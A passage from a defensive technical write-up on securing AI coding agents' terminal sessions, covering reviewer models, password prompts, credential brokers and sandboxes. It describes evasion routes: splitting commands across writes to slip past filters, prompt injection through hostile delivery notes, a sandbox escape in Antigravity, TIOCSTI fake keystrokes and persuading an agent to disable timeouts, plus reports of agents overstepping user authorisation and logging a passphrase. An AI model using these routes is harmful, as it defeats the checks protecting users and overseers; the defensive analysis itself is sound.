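| 2 | ECT count(*), then a line break | psql stores the line and waits for the rest |
| 3 | FROM orders, then a line break | psql stores this line too |
| 4 | a semicolon, then a line break | the server runs the query and returns the number of orders |

None of the calls contains SELECT, yet psql receives a complete SELECT statement. A forbidden word could get past a filter in the same way. An agent might also split its input without trying to avoid the filter, for example because its harness has separate calls for pasting text and pressing Enter.

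The filter could join the writes and wait for a complete statement before checking it, but it would also have to track any edits. If the agent writes "helpo", presses Backspace twice and writes "lo", the result is "hello". The Up key may bring back an earlier line and Tab may complete a name, so part of the final text comes from the receiving program and never appears in a write call.

A stricter harness could accept only complete lines of ordinary characters. This would stop the agent from splitting words between calls, but also from using most text editors and pagers. The filter would still miss connections between lines. For example, one line in a shell can store the word "hello" under the name "greeting", and a later line can print whatever "greeting" contains.

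To handle such cases, the filter would have to track everything the session has stored, including changes made by the programs it runs. The shop could much more easily give the agent a few fixed queries than build a filter that correctly interprets everything the agent could type into psql.

### How a reviewer model decides

A reviewer model reads the proposed action together with some of what led to it, so it can recognise a harmful command that no list includes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how this works in Codex:

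1. When the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox and the user has turned on Auto-review, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person.
2. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session. This usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does. It then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.
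4. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer method or ask the user.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. This limits how often an agent under an outsider's influence can rephrase a refused action. The user can allow one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

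In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrated auto-review with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

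Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 actions, so the reviewer model saved a great deal of time. The illustration doesn't show how accurate the model was, because it gives no count of harmful actions among the 713 approved or harmless ones among the seven refused. OpenAI also cautions that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

### Do reviewers check write calls?

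OpenAI's list of actions that trigger Auto-review includes commands that request extra rights, blocked network requests, file edits outside the permitted folders, some third-party tool calls and visits to new websites. The list omits write calls, and anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. An agent could therefore type code into a sandboxed Python session without review, although a blocked network request from that code could still trigger one.

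The gap matters more when a program already has access beyond the sandbox. In the shop's example, the reviewer could reasonably let psql reach the live database, and the later deletion might then run without another review.

OpenAI's reviewer could check terminal input more closely if the terminal server were connected through MCP. The reviewer handles third-party tool calls that require approval, and the user can configure which calls do. If the server's write tool required approval, the reviewer would receive every write.

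Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, file reading and edits inside the project skip the reviewer model, but shell commands and calls to external tools go to it unless a user's rule already allows them. By that description, the reviewer would also receive each write call to an MCP terminal server.

Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes tool results because hostile text enters a session mainly through them, and removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

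This design protects the reviewer from a hostile delivery note, but it also hides the screen. The reviewer could read the agent's earlier inputs, so it could join the four pieces of the SQL query. But if it received "yes" and a session identifier, it couldn't see the question that "yes" answers. It also couldn't tell that a remote connection had dropped and left the local shell waiting for input. OpenAI's reviewer can receive the program's output, which would help in both cases, but the output may contain instructions from an outsider, and the reviewer might follow them.

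### Reported error rates

A miss is a harmful action that the reviewer allows, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks. The companies measured these on different actions, so their figures can't be compared directly. In an "overeager" action, an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| What the company tested | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: real requests that users had approved | not measured | about 0.9% |
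| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | not measured |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injection (running hostile code, stealing secrets, uploading data) | 0.7% | not measured |
| OpenAI: the same test with deletions and data tampering included | 9.8% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 10,000 real tool calls | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% | not measured |

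OpenAI's 0.9% is an approximate false-alarm rate, because users may have approved some requests they should have refused. Its best result, a 0.7% miss rate, excludes deletions and tampering, the kind of action that threatens the shop. When the test includes them, the miss rate is 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

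Anthropic's 17% comes from real mistakes by agents, so it is more informative than a result from a synthetic test. But the sample is only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The 17% also reflects a choice about how cautious the reviewer should be. Anthropic's first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary tool calls. A second, slower stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught.

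Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong refusals than right ones, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer model with a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate would block about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones. Users who see mostly mistaken refusals might start overriding them by habit.

#### Later tests by Anthropic

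In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers stopped 13.6%. It also reported that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

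Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Without the reviewer, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves account for nearly all of Claude's result. With full access, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

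#### Harder cases

Tests designed to find a reviewer's weak points can give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where actions the user had authorised closely resembled ones they hadn't. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds of action that auto mode sends to it. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were chosen to be unusually difficult.

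A reviewer that relies on the user's messages also relies on any text pasted into them. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every proposed call when the instruction for it was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but developers also paste error reports and customer messages into their requests. If a developer copied a hostile delivery note into her message, the reviewer might treat it as her own instruction.

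In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* showed that text hidden in third-party code could get both companies' agents to run an attacker's program in these modes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reported that the researchers had informed both companies, but it included no reply from either.

These errors affect many people who never chose to use a reviewer model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

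### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Some harmful effects don't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command to update a database's structure also removed three tables.

The paper's solution is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database example, the reviewer blocked the command because the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median decision time was 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it. The sandbox run added about half a second for each allowed command, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents.

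Before a git command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode gives the reviewer the current state of the code repository. A harness for interactive sessions could likewise give the reviewer the details that a good approval request would show a person.

A trial run is harder for a write call, because the harness would need a copy of the session and its state. For the shop's database, the harness could run the deletion in a transaction on a separate connection, count the affected rows and then undo it. The count could be wrong if session 7 had uncommitted changes. The deletion might also trigger something outside the database that the harness couldn't undo, such as an email to a customer.

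## Passwords and other questions a program asks

An agent sometimes sends input to answer a question a program has printed. Suppose the shop's developer has set up the read-only role, so her saved settings no longer connect to the live database as the owner. Her agent traces the failed orders to a column too short for the payment system's new codes. Only the owner can change the column, so the agent tries to reconnect as the owner, and psql displays a password prompt. The agent doesn't have the password. It could ask the developer for it in the chat and type it in, but then the model would read it and the harness might log it.

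Copilot CLI user rameshreddy-adutla reports in *Security Risk* that a git command needed the passphrase for an SSH key (a password that unlocks a key stored on the user's machine). The agent asked the user for the passphrase and sent it to the terminal with a write call, and the passphrase then appeared in the agent's logs. According to the same report, the agent's own security guidelines prohibited this.

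### Three kinds of question

| What the program wants | Examples | What the answer does | Who should answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | a project's name, a port number | fills in a value | the agent, if the user's request or the project settles the value |
| Consent | overwrite a file, trust a server, accept licence terms | permits a consequence | the user, or a rule she set beforehand |
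| Proof of identity | a password, passphrase, PIN or verification code | unlocks an account's rights | the user, typing where the model can't read, or a separate component that holds the secret |

A question's wording can hide whether it is a request for information or for consent. "File to overwrite:" looks like a request for information, but answering it destroys a file. Software can handle some questions of consent better than a person can, as when an SSH client compares fingerprints itself. But accepting licence terms may bind the developer or her employer, and she may not want an agent to do that for her.

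A sudo password prompt verifies the developer's identity, but it also serves as a request for her consent. Typing the password may be the last thing she does before a command runs as root, so she needs to see the command along with the password field.

Default answers make consent questions riskier. Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) introduced detection of input requests in Visual Studio Code. The editor passed each question to the user in the chat, with the program's default or first option as the main button. This is convenient when a script asks for several confirmations, but the program's author chose the default and may have had a different situation in mind.

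A program can also skip its questions. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.121* (2026) describes an environment variable, VSCODE_AGENT, that marks commands started by an agent so that a program can skip prompts that would block the session. Skipping a question about a project's name does little harm, but a program that skips "Overwrite?" and assumes yes overwrites the file without anyone's agreement.

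### From typing passwords to intercepting them

In Visual Studio Code 1.103, the user answered the program's questions. With send_to_terminal, the agent could answer them too. The April 2026 release notes give an SSH password prompt as the example but don't explain where the agent would get the password. If the user had typed it into the chat, the model would already have it.

Six weeks later, Microsoft described this as a risk, because an agent that handles such a prompt could capture a secret or send it again somewhere else. Version 1.121, released on May 20, 2026, intercepts prompts for passwords, passphrases, PINs and verification codes. What happens next depends on the permission mode:

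- In the default mode, the chat shows a dialog that takes the user to the terminal, where she types the secret herself.
- If commands run without approval, the editor cancels the command and tells the model not to retry it or ask for the secret.

Cancelling is sensible in the second case because there may be nobody at the keyboard, but it means an unattended agent can't complete a task that needs a typed password.

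Some accounts, including Flores's in *VS Code Weekly*, date the change a week earlier, to version 1.120. Flores listed sudo, ssh and GitHub's login command among the prompts the editor recognises. But Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) doesn't list the feature. Flores may have seen it in a pre-release build.

The editor's current page on approvals doesn't mention the interception. It describes Autopilot, a mode in which, according to Microsoft, the agent responds automatically to questions that would otherwise block progress. These may be questions the agent asks the user rather than questions a program asks. A developer who relies on the interception can test it in her usual mode with a short script that asks for a made-up password.

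### How detection works and what it misses

A harness has to infer whether a program is waiting for input, based on the program's output, its silence or the terminal's settings. Visual Studio Code used a language model to make this judgement until version 1.116 removed that step, which had caused extra model calls, according to Visual Studio Magazine.

The editor also matches output against text patterns, and a code change by ba-work (2026), in *outputMonitor*, shows how two of them failed. One treated any line ending with a colon and a space as a question, so ordinary log lines such as "Last Command:" made the agent pause. Another, meant for questions that offer a default in brackets, such as "package name: (test)", also matched a popular style of shell prompt that shows the current git branch in brackets after a colon. On machines with that style, the agent paused for about two minutes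 after every command.

The fix, which Microsoft merged on May 11, 2026, divided the patterns into a strict set and a broad set. The editor now uses the broad set only when it has separate evidence that the foreground program is holding its standard input open. Otherwise, it uses only the strict set, so "Enter your name:" and "File to overwrite:" no longer match. The agent makes fewer unnecessary pauses, but it may assume a program is busy when it is waiting for an answer.

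That code handles questions in general, and Microsoft's notes don't explain how the editor recognises a password prompt. If it also relies on text, the history of Emacs suggests that the patterns have to cover many different wordings. Emacs, a text editor that can run other programs inside it, hides what the user types when it recognises a password prompt. Its pattern, reproduced on the documentation page *Variable*, includes words for "password" in more than 20 languages, but it has still missed prompts in English. Pit--Claudel (2016), in *bug#22942*, reported that a password manager asked for a new password twice. Emacs recognised "Enter password" but not "Retype password", so it showed the second entry in clear text.

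If a password prompt goes undetected in an agent's terminal, the agent sees the question as ordinary output and may try to answer it, perhaps by asking the user for the password in the chat. But if the editor cancels commands at anything that looks like a password prompt, a false alarm, such as a log line that ends in "Password:", could stop a harmless task.

The terminal's settings are better evidence of a password prompt than the words on the screen. A terminal normally echoes input, meaning it displays each character as the user types it. Programs usually turn echo off before they read a password, and a harness that controls the pseudo-terminal can check this. Text editors and psql's line editing also turn echo off, but they usually turn off canonical (line-by-line) mode too, while most password prompts keep it on. A harness could therefore check whether echo is off and canonical mode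 is on.

This check fails on a remote login. During an SSH session, the local terminal passes every key to the remote machine, which decides what to echo. When sudo on that machine asks for a password, the local terminal's settings therefore stay the same as they were at the remote shell's command prompt.

### False password prompts

Detection can at best establish that a program is requesting a secret, not which program it is or whether it should have the secret. Any process can print "Password:" and turn off echo. Python's standard getpass module, by Lauder, van Rossum and Smith, does both for any script and lets the script choose the prompt's wording.

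Suppose an agent installs a package whose setup script prints a copy of sudo's password prompt and stores the answer. The editor detects the prompt and shows a dialog directing the developer to the terminal, where she types her password. The package's author now has the password, even though the model never received it. The dialog may have made the prompt look more legitimate, because she trusts the editor.

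In one common SSH login method, the server writes the prompt that the user sees. It could therefore ask for the passphrase to a key on the developer's own machine, even though a server never needs that passphrase.

A genuine prompt can also disappear before the developer answers it. SSH servers typically close a login that nobody completes within about two minutes. If she types her password after that without checking the screen again, the local shell may receive it as a command. The shell would print an error message that repeats the password, and the agent would read it with the rest of the output.

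The foreground-process check described earlier can reduce these risks on the local machine if the harness shows the developer the result and checks again just before it delivers the secret. That would detect the expired login and reveal that a setup script, not sudo, was waiting.

Replies triggered by text alone are a poor fit for secrets. Microsoft's *Terminal Advanced* describes "auto replies", which send a fixed answer whenever an exact sequence of output appears. This is reasonable for dismissing a routine confirmation, but if the answer were a password, any process that printed that sequence would receive it.

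### Docker's separate path for sudo

A credential broker is a component that obtains or holds a secret and passes it to the program that needs it, without sending it through the model. Docker's agent has a small broker for sudo, named sudo_askpass in Docker's *Shell Tool*. It is off by default. Without it, a sudo command that needs a password hangs until it times out, because the agent's commands have no terminal where sudo can ask for the password.

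With the setting on, a command goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a shell command that contains sudo, and the usual approval rules apply.
2. The harness adds three environment variables to that command. Together they tell sudo which helper program to run for a password, and give the helper the location of a private socket and a session token. (A socket is a channel through which two programs on one machine exchange data.)
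3. When sudo needs the password, it starts the helper, and the harness shows the user a field that masks what she types.
4. The password travels through the socket to the helper and on to sudo, which checks it and runs the command as root.
5. The model receives the command's output.

Docker states that the password never appears on the command line or in the logs, and that the agent doesn't store it. The environment variables contain only the socket's location and the token, and the socket is in a directory that other users can't open.

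That directory doesn't keep out programs that run under the developer's account. Every child process of a command that uses sudo can see the three variables. The documentation doesn't mention a check on which process is asking, so a hostile script in the same command could presumably run the helper itself and receive whatever the user types. The masked field hides the password from the model but doesn't prove that sudo asked for it.

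The feature's other limits mostly cause failures rather than leaks. It works only on Unix systems and needs a person present, because a run without a user interface declines the prompt. It recognises plain "sudo" in common shells, but not sudo called by its full path or from inside another script. The user must answer within the command's time limit, which is 30 seconds unless the agent asks for more.

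Docker's *User Prompt Tool*, part of the same product, lets the agent ask the user questions, and its suggested uses include collecting credentials. The answers go to the agent, so this tool can expose the passwords that sudo_askpass keeps from it. A developer who turns on sudo_askpass should therefore also tell the agent not to request passwords through the User Prompt Tool, though an instruction is a much weaker guarantee than a separate channel.

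### Refusing to handle the login

Some products leave the login to the user. OpenClaw's command tool blocks the command that connects OpenClaw to a chat service, because that command starts an interactive login. OpenClaw tells the user to run it in a terminal on the host machine, or to use the chat service's login tool if there is one. The rule covers only that command, so it doesn't stop an agent from starting ssh or sudo.

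According to a reply in the forum thread *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, the model in Cursor refused to handle a sudo password because it treated the password as a leaked credential. The suggested workaround was to open the command's full terminal and type the password there. The user replied that the agent moved on without showing a password prompt.

Another Cursor user, in *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY*, had spent a month or two copying every sudo command into a separate terminal and pasting the results back. In a third thread, *Agent Terminal*, a user explained how to build a helper that opens a password window for sudo, on the same principle as Docker's. Some people will build their own broker if a product doesn't supply one, and a built-in version is probably safer than a script copied from a forum.

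### What the agent can do after the login

If the model never sees a password, the password can't end up in the conversation log or go to the company that runs the model, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can't send it out. A stolen password can still work after the session ends and may work on other systems.

Once the developer types the password to unlock rights, the agent's next write call has those rights, whether or not the model saw the password.

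| What she typed the password for | What the agent can then do without another password |
| --- | --- |
| One sudo command through Docker's helper | nothing more as root once that command ends |
| One sudo command in a shell that stays open | usually, run further sudo commands for some minutes |
| A root shell | run anything as root until the shell closes |
| An SSH login | run anything the remote account can, until the connection closes |
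| psql as the owner | run any statement the owner can, until psql disconnects |

Docker's agent does best here because each call to its shell tool gets a fresh shell with no terminal, so sudo's record of a recent password doesn't carry over to the next call. The Cursor user who had lost sudo missed being able to enter the password once and then use sudo in the agent's shell for a while without entering it again. Even with Docker's agent, a single root command can make lasting changes, including to the rules about who needs a password for sudo.

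An intercepted prompt also protects nothing if the same password is in a file that the agent can read.

In the shop, the developer could type the owner's password directly into psql so that the agent can lengthen the column. But the delivery notes would still be in the model's context, and the agent's next line could delete the orders without triggering another prompt. It would be safer to use a broker that holds the owner's password and accepts one complete statement at a time. The broker would show her the change to the column, run it over its own connection if she agrees, and return only the result. The agent's session would remain read-only.

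## Sandboxes, network limits and ending a session

Suppose the shop's developer has connected session 7 with a read-only role and moved the owner's password to a broker. The database server will then refuse a deletion prompted by text in a delivery note. The developer's computer is still exposed, because one backslash command in psql starts a shell with all her rights. A sandbox can restrict that shell. It is a set of limits on a process's use of files, the network and system calls, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine.

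### Why a sandbox suits a session

A filter or reviewer model has to predict what a line will do. With a sandbox, the operating system decides whether to allow access when a process tries to open a file or a connection. The same limits therefore apply whether the agent typed the command all at once or in pieces, or ran a script it had never read.

The limits also apply to any program that the first one starts. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex's limits pass from each command to every process descended from it. If the agent opens a shell from a sandboxed psql, the shell is psql's child and has the same limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, says the main reason to rely on the operating system is that a harness can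 inspect a tool call before it runs but can't see or control the programs that the call then starts.

Linux has a feature called Landlock that lets a process restrict itself in this way. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), all the process's later children inherit the restriction, and they can add more restrictions but can't remove it. No command that an agent types into a shell under Landlock can therefore restore the lost access.

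Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before the limits took effect, so a harness should apply the limits before it starts the program. A sandboxed process may also be able to act through a program outside the sandbox. For example, a process that can reach Docker's background service can usually use it to start a container with access to the whole disk. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes access to such services as an exception to use sparingly.

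### What each mechanism blocks

| Mechanism | What it can block | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | access to files and the network, according to a profile written for the command | whatever the profile allows |
| Landlock (Linux) | access to folders, use of TCP ports, and signals to processes outside the sandbox | any server that uses a permitted port |
| seccomp (Linux) | chosen system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system | harmful uses of the permitted calls; it can't check file names |
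| Namespaces (Linux) | access to files, processes and networks outside a separate view of the system | everything that the harness puts in that view |
| Container | much the same as namespaces, with its own set of installed files | flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which it shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | direct access to the host's kernel, because it runs its own | folders and networks that the host shares with it |

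Products usually combine several of these. On Linux, Codex uses seccomp together with bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap starts with an empty file system, and the harness adds the folders the command needs, either writable or read-only. A process can't open files outside those folders, so the harness's developers don't have to list every sensitive file to block. Codex gives up much of this advantage by default, because it lets commands read files almost anywhere.

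A Landlock rule that allows connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, lets a process contact any server that uses that port. Egress control, which limits the destinations a process may contact, often relies on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved destinations. The sandbox blocks every other route to the network.

NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because agents run arbitrary code, which could exploit a flaw in a shared kernel. For most developers, though, an overly broad folder or network permission is probably a more likely problem, since an attacker can use it without exploiting a flaw.

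### Defaults in Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes for Codex on a user's own machine:

| Mode | Files that commands can change | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read-only | none | off |
| workspace-write | the workspace (the folder where Codex is working) and temporary folders | off, unless the user turns it on |
| danger-full-access | anything the user's account can change | anything the machine can reach |

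Codex recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, which keeps a history of changes, and read-only mode for other folders. Even in a writable workspace, it keeps the .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only. The .git folder holds the project's history and can hold scripts that git runs automatically.

If the user only turns on network access, commands can contact any destination. Rules for particular destinations require a second feature, network_proxy, which is off by default. Once turned on, the proxy blocks all external destinations until the user allows some. A rule that denies a destination overrides one that allows it, and local and private addresses stay blocked unless the user makes an exception.

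On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits. On Linux and Windows, it refuses unsupported combinations of rules. But the limits depend on the code that sets them up. *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, records a sandbox flaw in Codex that affected versions from 0.2.0 until the fix in 0.39.0.

OpenClaw's defaults are much looser. According to the June 2026 documentation for its exec tool, sandboxing is off by default, and commands on the host machine run without approval. If a call explicitly requests the sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw rejects the call instead of running the command on the host. An "elevated" option runs a command outside an active sandbox, but only if the user has enabled it for that session.

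### The controls that NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory. It bases them on its experience with attacks and gives no measurements of how well they work.

| Required control | Harm it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Block network access except to known destinations | An attacker sends out source code or keys, or opens a remote shell on the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | An attacker changes a file that runs automatically, such as a shell's startup file, or replaces a program the developer will use later |
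| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | An attacker adds a command that the harness will run later, often outside the sandbox |

The third control is necessary because many agents keep settings inside the project folder, where the first two controls would let a command change them. The settings may include hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at certain moments, such as when the user sends a message. If the agent saves a malicious hook and the user shares the project, the hook can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA says that only the user should edit these files, by hand, and that the harness shouldn't let the agent change them even with the user's approval.

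NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but Codex's default is less strict. A command that can read the developer's SSH keys can't send them anywhere while the network is off, but the keys may end up in the output that the model reads. Codex users can block reads of particular files, and NVIDIA suggests that companies set these blocks centrally so that individual users can't override them.

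### Could a sandbox replace approval?

People approve most prompts, including most of the dangerous ones, so an operating-system limit seems a better control than asking the user for approval. If nothing harmful can get out of the sandbox and the developer can accept losing what is inside it, asking her only adds delay. Codex lets users turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration of auto-review, most actions stayed inside the sandbox.

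But the developer may need the files in the workspace, and a command there can delete or corrupt her code without breaking any limit. If .git is read-only, she can restore work she has committed (saved to the project's history) but not changes made since. OpenAI advises frequent commits for this reason. Bubblewrap can also redirect all writes to a separate folder, leaving the original files unchanged, and the developer can then copy over the results she wants.

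Data can also leak through a permitted destination. If the sandbox allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download packages, an attacker may have an account on the same site and receive data there. *Permissions* says that Codex's network rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Even a lookup in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses, can carry a secret in the name being looked up, so NVIDIA recommends allowing only trusted DNS servers. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones such as a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, where a fixed rule is least likely to be right.

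Files pose a similar problem, but the harm comes later. Suppose the agent changes a test script in the shop's project folder, which it has permission to do. The next day the developer runs the tests in her own terminal, and the script runs with all her rights. *Permissions* warns about scripts, build steps and package manager hooks for this reason. She could read the changes first, or run the tests in the same sandbox, which would limit the damage even if she missed a harmful line.

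A local sandbox is weakest when the session's effects happen on another machine. It can allow or block the connection to the shop's database, but once the connection is open, a query and a deletion are both encrypted data sent to the same address. If session 7 still used the owner's account, any sandbox that allowed the connection would also let the deletion through. The same is true of a remote login. The limit has to be on the remote machine, as the read-only role is, or in a program between the two machines that can block individual statements.

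Finally, a session may start outside the sandbox. With the network off, psql can't reach a database on another machine, so the agent asks for permission to run it outside. If the developer agrees once, the local shell that psql can open has all her permissions again, and so does every later line the agent sends to psql. NVIDIA says that an action outside the limits should need fresh approval every time, but this is hard to apply to a session started outside them, because each later line could be such an action.

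Making one small opening in the sandbox would be safer than running psql outside it. The developer could set up a forwarder, a program that connects only to the shop's database, and allow the sandboxed psql to reach that forwarder and nothing else. A shell opened from psql would then still be in the sandbox. She could reasonably skip approval for tests that run without network access on a copy of the code. For the database session, she could skip approval if she would accept anything the read-only role and the forwarder allow.

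### Tools that run outside the boundary

A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, and a product may run some of its tools elsewhere. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind that the security company Pillar Security found in Antigravity, Google's coding editor. Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, limited the network, blocked writes outside the project folder and ran shell commands in a sandbox. But Antigravity treated its tool for finding files by name as a built-in tool rather than a shell command, and ran it before Secure Mode applied any of these limits.

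As in one of the attacks Trail of Bits described, the search program could read the model's search text as an option, and here the option ran other code. Since the agent could also create files freely, an outsider could instruct it to save a script and then run it through a search. Lisichkin confirmed that this worked with Secure Mode on. Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, Google marked it fixed on February 28, and Pillar published the details on April 20.

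A separator before the search text would have fixed this vulnerability. If the search program had run inside the sandbox, the script would still have run, but under Secure Mode's limits. Lisichkin therefore argues for isolation over better input checks.

The same gap can affect write calls. OpenAI notes that Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers, which have their own controls. An agent could therefore have a sandboxed shell from Codex and an unsandboxed one from a terminal server that someone connected later. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. A developer can check whether the sandbox covers each tool that runs commands by having the agent use the tool to try to create a harmless file in a folder that should be off limits.

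### When a confined program shares its parent's terminal

A sandboxed program can also escape by sending fake keystrokes to a terminal. Unix systems have long had an operation for this called TIOCSTI, which inserts a byte into the terminal's input queue as if someone had pressed a key. Linux man-pages' *TIOCSTI(2const)* (2026) describes it as "faking input".

If a developer starts a sandboxed program from her shell and both use the same terminal, the program can put a command in the terminal's input queue and exit, even though it can't open her files. Her shell then reads the command and runs it outside the sandbox. This can happen while the file and network limits work as intended, because they don't apply to her shell. NVD's *CVE-2017-5226 Detail* records this flaw in bubblewrap.

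Bubblewrap's developers first fixed the flaw by always detaching the sandboxed program from the terminal, but this broke job control, the shell feature that lets a person pause a program and resume it later. *Release 0.1.7 (CVE-2017-5226)* therefore made the fix an option, `--new-session`, and recommended that anyone who couldn't use it block TIOCSTI another way, such as with seccomp. A harness that calls bubblewrap without either measure can still have the flaw.

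Operating systems have restricted TIOCSTI itself. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *TIOCSTI hardening*, Android has limited terminal operations to an approved list since 2015, and OpenBSD made TIOCSTI do nothing in 2017. Cook's *tty* (2022) added a switch to Linux that turns TIOCSTI off, but left TIOCSTI on by default. Oracle's *TIOCSTI Hardening Option* recommends always turning it off on Oracle Linux, though processes with a powerful administrator right can still use it. A related operation can fake input on Linux's text-only consoles, but a discussion in Openwall (2023) rates it as much less severe because it doesn't work in terminal windows or over SSH.

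Another fix is to give the confined program its own pseudo-terminal, so that any input it fakes goes into a queue that no shell outside the sandbox reads. *TIOCSTI is a kernel problem* (de Boyne Pollard, 2023) reports that a Linux developer proposed this for programs such as sudo. Agent harnesses often create a pseudo-terminal for each session anyway, so they avoid the problem if the whole session is in the sandbox. The problem can return if the agent opens an ordinary shell and starts a sandboxed program from there, because the shell and the program then share a terminal.

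### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

Running a program under a separate account with few rights is an older way to confine it, and can make other controls easier to enforce. OpenAI found this when it built Codex's sandbox for Windows. Wiesen's first version tried to block network access by setting environment variables that pointed common tools at a dead address. This stopped many ordinary programs, but any program could ignore the variables and connect directly.

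A firewall would have been stronger, but Windows couldn't apply a firewall rule only to the agent's commands while they ran under the developer's account. The current version creates two local accounts for the sandbox and blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setup requires administrator rights.

The new accounts couldn't read the developer's personal folder, so the setup gives them read access to it and to other common locations, to match what she can read. This keeps her tools working, but the separate accounts no longer prevent her private files from being read. The separate account suggested earlier for the shop would keep that protection, since it can't read the owner's password.

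Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen secret is useful. NVIDIA suggests starting the sandbox with few or no secrets and using a broker that issues temporary tokens for the current task. Codex's cloud version makes some secrets available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts.

Neither measure ends a session that is already open. PostgreSQL, for example, checks whether a password has expired when a client logs in, so a connection made a minute before the expiry can stay open for days. An SSH login usually works the same way. A short-lived credential therefore needs a separate limit on session length.

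### Ending a session completely

OpenClaw stops a command after 30 minutes by default, even if it runs in the background. But the model can set a different limit for each call, and a limit of zero turns the timeout off. This is useful for a development server that has to keep running. However, the timeout gives little protection against an attacker, who could persuade the agent to turn it off. The harness should set a maximum that the model can't change, and it could also close a session after a set number of minutes without a write call.

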